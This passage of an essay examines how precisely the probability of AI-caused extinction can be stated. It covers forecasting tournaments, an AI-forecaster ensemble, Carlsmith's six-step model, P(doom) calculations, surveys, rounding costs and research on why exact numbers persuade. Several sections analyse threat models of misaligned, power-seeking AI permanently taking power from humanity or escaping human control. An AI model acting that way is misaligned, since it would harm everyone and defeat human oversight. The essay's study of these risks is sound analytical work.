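In late January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", a phrase similar to the one that had embarrassed Kent. It would have fitted whether or not Russia invaded. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent by 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Because the forecasts were numbers, anyone could see when the forecasters changed their minds and by how much, and could score them afterwards.

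If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and survival would be consistent with both "could" and "10 percent." But giving a number can still commit a speaker to other numbers. One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor describes two people, one who puts the risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. Both consider a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives the attack a 1 percent chance and would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80 percent chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2 percent.

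The first person has made a mistake. A 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to today's estimate, which is already ten times the figure they gave. The second person's numbers are consistent, but this person has to lower their estimate to 9.2 percent if the attack never comes. The attack accounts for 0.8 × 10.2, or 8.16 points of the 10, which leaves 1.84 points for the 20 percent of cases without an attack, and 1.84 divided by 0.2 is 9.2. Nobody could have found the first person's mistake if that person had said "remote" and "somewhat less remote" instead of giving numbers.

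Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, so people have tried to test accuracy on events that resolve sooner. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included both subject experts and superforecasters, people with proven records on questions such as elections and wars. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that superforecasters gave much lower chances of catastrophe than the experts, and that the gap was widest for AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on these, so the scores give us no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

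The organisers also measured how well participants predicted one another's answers, which can be scored without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. The participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. However, someone can accurately predict other forecasters' answers without knowing whether those answers are right.

Scoring predictions has at least revealed one shared mistake, which was underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, which had been too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better. This matters for extinction estimates because many people think faster progress is more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026),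 the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. A superforecaster whose low estimate depended on slow progress should now raise it, but someone whose low estimate depended on AI being easy to control has much less reason to.

### Small disasters as a test

The best developed attempt to make these forecasts accountable is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the system of AI forecasters that Harford described under a slightly different name. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, launched it in September 2026. It uses four leading AI models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a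 short explanation and its main sources. The published forecast is the median of the four.

The largest harm the models forecast is the death of a tenth of humanity, which is still far from extinction. The smaller harms are defined by thresholds for total losses from AI-related incidents, including cyberattacks and misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions). Either deaths or damage can meet a threshold, with 100,000 deaths counted the same as $220 billion of damage.

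The table shows forecasts dated 10 September 2026 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), next to human experts' answers to similar questions from May and June of that year. All figures are for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

| Deadline | Caused by AI: AIRO | Caused by AI: experts | Any cause: AIRO | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
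| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The 6 percent for 2050 conceals a wide spread, from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. (Harford gave it as under 5 percent. Since the models forecast again every week, it may simply have changed.)

Smaller AI disasters should provide some feedback on forecasts fairly soon. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2035. The public gave only 35 percent for 2050, so the outcome may count against either the public's forecast or those of the other two groups.

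A forecaster who has correctly predicted how often AI causes deadly accidents has shown some understanding of AI and of the people who run it. That would be some reason to trust the same forecaster about larger accidents. Forecasters who keep predicting accidents that never happen would deserve less trust.

But extrapolating from fifty deaths to human extinction is much harder for AI than for asteroids, where small and large impacts obey the same physics. The institute's panel expected smaller AI disasters to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. When researchers asked AI models how AI would cause an existential catastrophe, 88 percent of the answers named loss of control over AI, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting power cuts and still know nothing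 about whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

Small disasters might even make large ones less likely. Some of the institute's forecasters expected early disasters to frighten governments into imposing protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a bad decade of accidents would be a reason to lower the estimate for the largest disasters. But the accidents could also show that nobody can control these systems, which would be a reason to raise it, so we can't tell from the number of accidents alone which way to revise the estimate.

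Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly this success fades on unfamiliar ones. Both have forecast AI progress poorly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, adds that people who predicted the technology well did much worse on politics and culture. An extinction forecast requires skill at both kinds of prediction, because it depends on what governments do as well as what AI can do.

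I think a run of bad forecasts about the smaller losses would be a good reason to ignore AIRO's 6 percent, while a run of good ones would make it only somewhat more believable.

### Decisions without a stated probability

Defenders also argue that people rely on probabilities even when they refuse to state them. The Forecasting Research Institute holds that "all decision-making implicitly relies on prediction". In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the institute's researchers, says that policy debates usually assume the risk is big enough to matter without anyone saying how big. When someone publishes a figure, others can dispute it.

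An action does imply something about the odds, but usually much less than a percentage. Suppose a £20 smoke alarm would halve the expected damage from a fire that would otherwise cost £100,000. The alarm is worth buying if the chance of such a fire is above 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100,000), or one in 2,500. Buying it shows only that the buyer puts the chance above that threshold. They don't need to know whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten, since they would buy the alarm either way.

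Institutions often act without a forecast. *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* describes approaches from disaster research and safety science that don't start with one. A town can ban building on a flood plain without predicting the year of the next flood. A government can restrict an AI model because of what it can do in tests, even if ministers disagree wildly about the risk of extinction. A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* says that an official offered a bill that halves the risk will want it whatever the initial risk was. A starting figure as precise as 27.45 percent would not help the official decide.

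That's true if the bill costs little. If it is expensive, halving a 10 percent risk may be worth the money when halving a one-in-a-million risk isn't. A threshold can also include a probability. Many risk-management frameworks call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", which would normally trigger compulsory measures, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A regulator can't apply that rule without estimating the chance. Even choosing cheap, reversible steps means assuming that a warning will probably arrive in time for stronger ones.

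Gowers's case shows that an estimate starts to matter when the commitment is large. He didn't need one to join the safety institute's advisory panel, because that commitment was small. But he had avoided reading about the subject for fear of what he might come to believe. He wondered whether, if he concluded that AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it.

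So the argument works best for decisions that involve large sacrifices, but the available numbers are least adequate for those decisions. A government considering a halt to AI development would need a conditional forecast of what would happen if it acted. Alexander reports that AI forecasters were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

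### Digits and audiences

If all these arguments succeed, they show that a person may reasonably put a number on the chance of AI extinction, but not how precisely to state it. Alexander admits that anyone who gave the chance of a Mars landing as 45.11782 percent would "sound like a loon". He defends whole percentages by citing research in which superforecasters' extra digits made their forecasts more accurate, but those forecasts were about events whose outcomes people could check.

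Kent cut his first chart from eleven grades of likelihood to five because the evidence didn't support such sharp distinctions and readers wouldn't notice them. By that standard, AIRO's 12.3 percent for 2100 has at least one digit too many. The case for subjective probabilities doesn't justify reporting tenths of a percent when the models' answers for 2050 differ by a factor of five.

The arguments also don't show that the speaker should announce the number to everyone. Alexander says that people who wonder how much evidence is behind a probability can ask. The State Department planner did ask Kent, who answered in an informal conversation. Millions of strangers reading a post on X can't do that, and many will see only the number.

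Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide its nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The accompanying text was full of warnings, but the analysts worried that someone would separate the tables from it, so they printed a notice in red across the tables forbidding anyone to use them without the warnings. Hubinger's post had no similar notice to keep readers from dropping its "more than".

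## Whether the digits carry information

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested Kent's view that intelligence evidence supports only a few levels of likelihood. They took 888,328 forecasts about world politics, made each one less precise, and measured the loss of accuracy.

### What rounding does to a forecast

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its 1,832 volunteers gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. Two bins match the precision of an analyst who writes only "we judge that this will happen". Three match a scale of low,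 moderate and high confidence, and seven match a list of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain".

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 percent chance to a coup that never happens. The forecast's Brier score is 0.0016, where lower is better. If the forecast is rounded to the midpoint of one of seven equal bins, it becomes about 7 percent and scores 0.005. With three bins it becomes 17 percent and scores 0.028, and with two it becomes 25 percent and scores 0.0625. But if the coup had happened, the rounded forecasts would have scored better than the original. So over many questions, rounding makes scores worse only if the original figures contained some information.

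They did. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The superforecasters, the top 2 percent each year, lost by far the most. Their average percentage losses are so large partly because they were often nearly certain and right, which gives a score close to zero, so even a small loss is a large percentage of it. On the median question their losses were 10, 55 and 142 percent, still well above anyone else's. Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but that in geopolitical forecasting, using too few categories discards the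 beliefs of the most accurate people.

This counts against the view that a number based only on judgement is worthless. The volunteers' digits were informative even though the organisers didn't choose questions that suited statistical models and the volunteers mostly relied on an improvised mixture of evidence. This didn't depend on being good at maths, since education and numeracy scores predicted almost nothing once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill, though an hour of training in probability helped.

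The study gives less support to very fine figures. It estimates that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. A typical forecaster outside that group managed between three and four. These estimates are cautious because the test counts a distinction only when there are enough forecasts to confirm it, but they fall far short of showing that anyone can tell 16 percent from 17.

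Friedman and colleagues also expected rounding to reduce accuracy more for people who often used numbers other than multiples of ten, but they found no reliable sign of this among forecasters of similar skill. Writing "23 percent" rather than "20 percent" apparently doesn't show that someone knows more.

### Why extinction is a harder case

The average forecast in the study came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show how precision relates to accuracy over several years. Rounding made their shorter and longer forecasts less accurate by similar amounts, which is mildly encouraging, but even the longer ones covered a very short period compared with a forecast for 2100.

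A bigger difficulty is that the test needs known outcomes. The forum post *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes an imaginary forecaster, Omar, who always gives five decimal digits, such as a 24.566 percent chance of a North Korean missile test, and discusses at what point those digits become noise. Anyone with enough of Omar's past forecasts could round them more and more coarsely and see when the score starts to get worse. This can't be done for extinction forecasts, because nobody has a set of past ones with known outcomes.

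The study's results for low probabilities matter most here, because many extinction estimates are low. When the researchers moved forecasts between 0 and 14 percent to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' scores became 86 percent worse on average. Scores for forecasters as a whole became only 3.4 percent worse on average, and on the median question rounding slightly improved them. So fine distinctions among small probabilities were valuable from people with proven skill and roughly useless from most others, and we can't tell which kind of forecaster is giving an extinction estimate.

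### Six guesses multiplied together

We can at least look at where the digits of an extinction estimate come from. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the funder Open Philanthropy, split the danger into six steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. He gave each step a probability and multiplied them to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The last two columns show how the estimate changes if every guess moves by ten points, capped at 100 percent.

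| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's guess | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, powerful AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Building a safe version is much harder than building a dangerous one that looks attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
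| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Carlsmith's middle estimate multiplies out to 5.1376 percent. His six guesses are all multiples of five, so "65 percent" presumably means something between 62.5 and 67.5. If all six were at the bottom of their ranges, the estimate would be 3.9 percent, and if all were at the top, it would be 6.6 percent. The rounding of the inputs alone therefore makes the first digit of 5.1376 doubtful and the other four meaningless.

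Moving all six guesses the same way is an extreme test, because independent errors would partly cancel. But one person's errors may not be independent. Carlsmith notes that the people he discusses these issues with most are heavily selected for being worried about them, and their influence could push several of his guesses up together. When he tried his own low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood.

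Carlsmith reports his estimate as "~5%", which is about as much precision as the inputs allow. An appendix repeats the argument in three steps instead of six, and his guesses for those steps multiply to 4.55 percent, which he also reports as "~5%". In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent, so the change in a year was about as large as the original figure.

The exercise still has a point, because a reader can replace any of the inputs, as with Ord's two guesses. Somebody who thinks safe AI will be easy to build can change the third guess from 40 to 10 percent and get an answer of 1.3 percent. Seeing the original product to four decimal places wouldn't help them do that.

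### From 2.76 percent to 17.42

Two forum essays by Liam Robins show how much can change behind a figure with two decimal places. The earlier one, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), works through a list of claims drawn up by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom. Any one of the claims, such as that AI won't greatly exceed human intelligence, would mean humanity survives if it were true. Robins gave each claim a probability, admitting that one of them came from "nothing but vibes", and arrived at a 30.63 percent chance of doom by 2040.

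Robins found this too high and multiplied it by three more numbers: 0.75 because past predictions of humanity's end had been wrong, 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem worried either. The result was 2.76 percent, in the middle of the 1 to 5 percent he had believed before starting. He flagged this as a possible sign of bias.

The calculation also contains a mistake. Robins called the three numbers Bayes factors but multiplied the percentage by them. A Bayes factor compares how likely some evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false, and it should multiply the odds. Multiplying the odds here, 30.63 to 69.37, by the same three numbers gives a probability of 3.8 percent. Correcting this one step changes the risk by a whole percentage point, though the essay's title stated it to the nearest hundredth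 of a point.

Eleven days later, Robins had revised the essay and put 3.38 percent in its new title. In a debate that Shapira published as *His P(Doom) Doubles at the End*, Robins went from about 3 percent to 8 percent. He then published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

AI had progressed quickly in the meantime, and AI systems had caused several incidents, but these raised Robins's starting figure only from 37.5 percent to 42.22 percent. Dropping the three multipliers mattered more. He no longer found humanity's survival so far reassuring, since nobody would be around to notice if it had ended, and he no longer thought AI developers would stop if they saw serious danger. He still deferred partly to superforecasters, although they had given AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, which it did. His new figure gives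 60 percent of the weight to their estimate of 0.88 percent and 40 percent to his own.

Putting both starting figures through both methods separates the two changes.

| | Starting from 37.5% (2025) | Starting from 42.22% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method, with three multipliers | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 2026 method, with a weighted average | 15.5% | 17.4% |

A year of news about AI adds less than two points in either row. Changing the method adds at least twelve.

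Robins calls the 60 percent weight largely arbitrary and says he could have averaged the two estimates on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same weights, gives 4.9 percent rather than 17.42 percent. The superforecasters' 0.88 percent also refers to a different event, a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the 17.42 percent isn't strictly the probability of any single event.

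The decimals have one use. Robins published the whole calculation without rounding, so readers can reproduce it and find the slip. That is a reason to keep them in the working, but a title tells readers what the author believes, and Robins writes that he isn't especially confident in the number and has wide error bars in both directions.

### Two answers from one survey

An essay entered in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, used a version of Carlsmith's steps to estimate a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe. Its author asked 42 people who follow AI risk for a probability at each step. When the author ignored the differences between their answers, the result was 18.7 percent. To account for those differences, the author had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times.

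Very low answers affected the product more than very high ones did. If somebody gives one step a 1 percent chance, the product can't exceed 1 percent, and an answer of 100 percent at another step doesn't raise it. About half of the 5,000 products were below 3 percent, while around one in twenty were 50 percent or more.

The 1.6 percent comes from summarising these products with the geometric mean of their odds. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 1 and 25 it is 5, while the ordinary average is 13. The geometric mean describes a typical result when results differ by large multiples. But somebody who thought each of the 5,000 products equally likely to be the true risk should use the ordinary average as their estimate, and that was close to the Future Fund's own 15 percent. The essay is right that an average can hide many low-risk possibilities, but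 it would be a mistake to quote 1.6 percent as the chance of catastrophe.

Here the choice of average changes the answer roughly tenfold, even though the 42 people's answers stay exactly the same.

### How far forecasters disagree

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The median estimates for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 were 12 percent among experts and 2.13 percent among superforecasters.

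AI researchers disagree with one another at least as much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked 655 of them to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 14.4 percent. A journalist could honestly report either figure as the researchers' estimate.

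The ".4" is unreliable even as a description of opinion. The 655 answers had a standard deviation of 22.2 percentage points, so the mean would typically shift by about 0.9 points in a new sample of the same size.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Other researchers in the survey answered a question about extinction caused by "future AI advances", with no time limit, and their median was again 5 percent. A third group answered a question about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet this group's median was 10 percent and its mean was 19.4 percent, compared with a mean of 16.2 percent for the broader question. Each group had hundreds of people, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Many respondents probably gave their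 first reaction to the wording.

Newer surveys show no sign of agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event about the danger, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The audience chose to attend, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Respondents picked ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, so the decimal place came only from averaging. At a February 2026 summit for people who work on existential risks, 59 answers about extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ran from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent.

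Some of the disagreement may be about how fast AI will improve. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

### What rounding costs

Suppose someone believes that the chance of extinction is 16 percent but says 20. The Brier score shows what this costs. If *p* is the probability they believe and *q* is the one they state, they should expect a score of

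*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Stating 16 percent gives an expected score of 0.1344, and stating 20 percent gives 0.1360. The difference is 0.0016, the square of the four-point gap. The difference equals the squared gap for any pair of figures, so a little rounding worsens the expected score very little.

| Change or difference | Points apart | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding 16.7% to 17% | 0.3 | 0.000009 |
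| Rounding 16% to 15% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Rounding 16% to 20% | 4 | 0.0016 |
| Tournament medians for extinction from any cause, 1% and 6% | 5 | 0.0025 |
| Sceptical and concerned groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, 0.12% and 20% | 19.9 | 0.040 |
| AI researchers' spread around their own mean | 22.2 | 0.049 |

The last row, 0.049, is about 31 times the squared error from rounding 16 percent to 20, so rounding adds little to the error already in the answers. Whatever the true probability is, the researchers' average squared distance from it must be at least 0.049, because that average is smallest when measured from their own mean. It could be much larger if the mean is wrong.

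The tournament's medians provide a weaker comparison, since the gap between them has only about one and a half times the effect of rounding 16 to 20. But medians hide most of the disagreement, including the hundredfold gap between individual estimates of extinction by AI.

Friedman and colleagues give a reason to avoid even rounding that loses little accuracy. Officials make many decisions, a few percentage points will change some of them, and nobody knows in advance which ones. That makes sense for an agency that approves hundreds of operations, but a government will face the decision to halt AI development very few times. The difference between 16 and 20 percent would matter only if the government's threshold for acting fell between them, and even then it should change the decision only if the government trusted the estimate to within four points.

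### Small probabilities

Rounding to the nearest percent can do real harm when the probability is small. Someone who believes the probability is 0.38 percent would report zero. The Brier score penalty for this is only about 0.000014, because it depends on the difference in percentage points, which is tiny.

On the logarithmic score, however, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. Nearly a fifth of the forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' data were 0 or 100 percent, and they had to change these to 1 and 99 percent before they could calculate logarithmic scores.

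Rounding 0.38 percent to zero also leads to wrong practical decisions. A 0.38 percent chance of a fire, or about one in 263, easily justifies buying a £20 smoke alarm, but somebody who believed the chance was zero would have no reason to buy one. In a cost-benefit analysis of extinction, the same rounding would remove about 30 million expected deaths, while rounding 16 percent to 20 would raise the number of expected deaths by a quarter.

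Real estimates are often this small. The 0.12 percent in Rosenberg and colleagues' study came from eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The institute's 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress is slow. Rounded to whole percentages, both estimates would become 0 percent, which would look like certainty that nothing will happen.

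A speaker can avoid this by rounding to one significant figure, which turns 0.38 percent into 0.4 percent, or about one in 250. Dropping the second digit is reasonable because it changes the estimate by only roughly 5 percent, while Ord's factor of three would allow anything from 0.13 to 1.1 percent. The rounded figure must still preserve the order of magnitude, because 0.4 percent and 4 percent could justify very different sacrifices.

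## Evidence that exact numbers signal expertise

Saying 16 percent instead of 20 adds little to a forecast's accuracy but may add more to the forecaster's influence. Psychologists have repeatedly found that exact numbers sway people more than round ones do, a finding they call the precision effect. They usually demonstrate it with anchors, numbers that people hear before making an estimate. People's estimates tend to stay closer to an anchor price of $29.75 than to one of $30.

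### Why an exact number might be persuasive

The philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation offers one explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, his maxims are that speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more, and be truthful, relevant and clear. These can conflict when a speaker lacks the evidence for the answer a listener wants. If a friend asks when the last bus leaves and you only half remember the timetable, you'll probably say "about quarter to twelve". If you say "11:42", your friend will assume you know the exact time.

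An exact figure also suggests that the detail matters. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 45 people about two reports of a marathon, one giving the winner's time as 2 hours 48 minutes and the other as 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. 82 percent thought the second report was more likely to mean a close finish, where hundredths of a second would matter.

In *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), Janiszewski and Uy proposed the rival explanation that people who hear an exact number think in smaller units, without reasoning about the speaker. Suppose two people each take eight mental steps down from a retail price to guess what the shop paid. One starts at $30, moves in whole dollars and stops at $22. The other starts at $29.75, moves in half-dollars and stops at $25.75.

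Janiszewski and Uy found in all five of their studies that people adjusted less from exact anchors than from round ones. FORRT's replication database entry, *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, lists one attempt to repeat part of this work. The attempt confirmed the precision effect but not a more complicated pattern reported in the original.

If Grice's account is right, extra digits in an extinction probability can make the speaker seem better informed. But if listeners are only adjusting from the stated number in smaller steps, the digits may pull their estimates towards the speaker's without improving the speaker's reputation.

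### A shop, a computer and a basketball player

Zhang and Schwarz tried to separate the explanations by changing where the number came from. They asked 112 Americans online to guess what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for $29.75 or $30. Half the participants read that this was the price at a major retailer. The others picked three shops from a list, saw a message that a computer was fetching and calculating prices, and were then shown the same $29.75 or $30 as the average price at those shops.

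| Where the price came from | Price shown | Average guess, compared with the price | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $30 | $8.20 below | $21.80 |
| Retailer | $29.75 | $4.70 below | $25.05 |
| Computer | $30 | $7.60 below | $22.40 |
| Computer | $29.75 | $8.10 below | $21.65 |

When a retailer supplied the price, guesses were $3.50 closer to the exact figure than to the round one. The gap was 0.82 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. When a computer supplied the price, guesses were no closer to the exact figure than to the round one.

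This is hard to explain if exact numbers simply make people think in smaller steps, because $29.75 has the same digits whoever supplies it. Grice's account explains it easily. A retailer chooses a price, but a program that averages three prices has to report whatever the division produces, so people have no reason to infer anything from the digits.

The experiment still doesn't show that participants thought the retailer was an expert. They might have thought only that a shop charging $29.75 had already cut its profit as far as it could. Each group also had only about 28 people, and chance alone could produce a contrast this strong between retailer and computer in nearly 4 of every 100 such experiments.

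Zhang and Schwarz then tested whether the detail had to be relevant. They told 104 people, mostly students, that LeBron James ranked fifth among 110 leading basketball players for shooting percentage, at either 50.2 or 50 percent. Some participants then guessed the percentage for Steve Nash, who ranked eighth. Excluding nine people who had misunderstood the task or given extreme answers, the average guess was 47.3 percent among those who had seen the exact figure and 41.0 percent among those who had seen the round one.

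The other participants guessed the score of Carmelo Anthony, who ranked 108th. They guessed 27.9 percent on average when given the exact figure and 32.0 percent when given the round one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tenths of a point might separate fifth place from eighth, but they don't help in guessing the score of a player 103 places below fifth.

To test whether people guessing Anthony's score had ignored James's, Zhang and Schwarz gave the Anthony question to another 70 students and told some of them nothing about James. Those told nothing guessed 42 percent on average, compared with 32.5 percent for students given James's exact score and 34.0 percent for those given the round one. So people did use James's score, but the decimal place made no difference.

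Zhang and Schwarz don't rule out smaller mental steps. They suggest that people may not think in fine units when the detail seems uninformative, in which case both explanations could be true. Later work on negotiations supports that compromise. In the three experiments of *How and Why Precise Anchors Distinctly Affect Anchor Recipients and Senders* (2017), people who received an exact opening offer thought the other side more competent, and this perception statistically accounted for the offer's stronger influence. People making the offers opened less ambitiously when they had to be exact, and the finer mental scale accounted for that effect.

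*How attribution of competence and scale granularity explain the anchor precision effect* (2020) reports support for both explanations from two more experiments, on negotiation and estimation. Inferred competence therefore contributes to the precision effect, but an audience may move towards an exact number without becoming more impressed by the person who gave it.

### Choosing whom to listen to

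In one experiment by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. An answer might give a distance as 20.85 miles or as 21 miles. The volunteers judged people who used more digits to be more confident. The Association for Psychological Science describes the experiment in *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*.

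Their other experiment was a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of various items. Audience members suggested prices such as $60 or $63, and participants chose which of them to have as advisers in later rounds. Participants preferred those who had suggested more exact prices.

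This is closer to the position of someone reading about AI risk, who has to decide which of several strangers deserves attention. Favoring exact guesses was also reasonable in the game, because an audience member who says $63 may well have seen the item in a shop, while one who says $60 is probably guessing. Oppenheimer's example of the habit going wrong is sports pundits, who are notorious for quoting exact statistics that are meaningless or misleading.

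In a preregistered experiment with 195 people, *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020) tested whether people follow advice more the more exact it is, or start to discount it once it becomes absurdly exact. The results favoured a steady increase in advice taking as exactness rose, though not a strong one. People who rated the advice more highly also followed it more, but the experiment didn't manipulate those ratings, so they may not be what caused people to follow it.

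Malia Mason, who studied exact opening offers in negotiations, told Columbia Business School that negotiators can use a precise number "to imply you've done your homework". Only about 2 percent of sellers on the property site Zillow listed their homes at an exact dollar amount, so a buyer who sees one might well assume the seller calculated it. But a seller who has done no homework can type $456,235 just as easily, so exact numbers should become weaker evidence of expertise as more people follow Mason's advice.

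### Whether exact speakers know more

Trusting exact answers makes sense if people mostly give them when they know the subject. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, tested whether people do this with 40 participants in Adelaide. Participants read 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number that didn't end in zero. After a two-minute break, they tried to recall 20 of the numbers and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Answers with fewer zeros at the end counted as more exact, so 4,310 was more exact than 4,300.

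Participants ended slightly more than half their answers in a zero, although none of the correct answers did. They seem to have rounded when they were unsure. The correlation between exactness and confidence averaged 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between exactness and accuracy was weak, averaging 0.22, but it was positive for 29 of the 40 people. It was stronger, at 0.51, in an earlier pilot in which 36 students answered general knowledge questions without studying first.

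More exact answers tended to be slightly more accurate even after the researchers accounted for how sure people said they were. So a listener who already knows how sure someone says they are can learn a little more from whether the answer is round.

But the correlations in the main experiment compare different answers from the same person. A person's exact answers tend to be better than their round ones, which doesn't show that people who speak exactly know more than people who round. The seven participants who gave exact answers every time had an average error of 23.3 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for everyone else, and were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that these seven filled in arbitrary final digits when they couldn't remember the real ones.

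Seven people are too few to say much about people who give exact numbers, but they illustrate a problem for anyone reading a single extinction probability in a headline. An exact figure is informative when it comes from someone who rounds when unsure, and a reader who has seen only one number from a stranger can't tell whether the stranger does that. Carlsmith's readers can judge this better because they can see that he rounded his answer.

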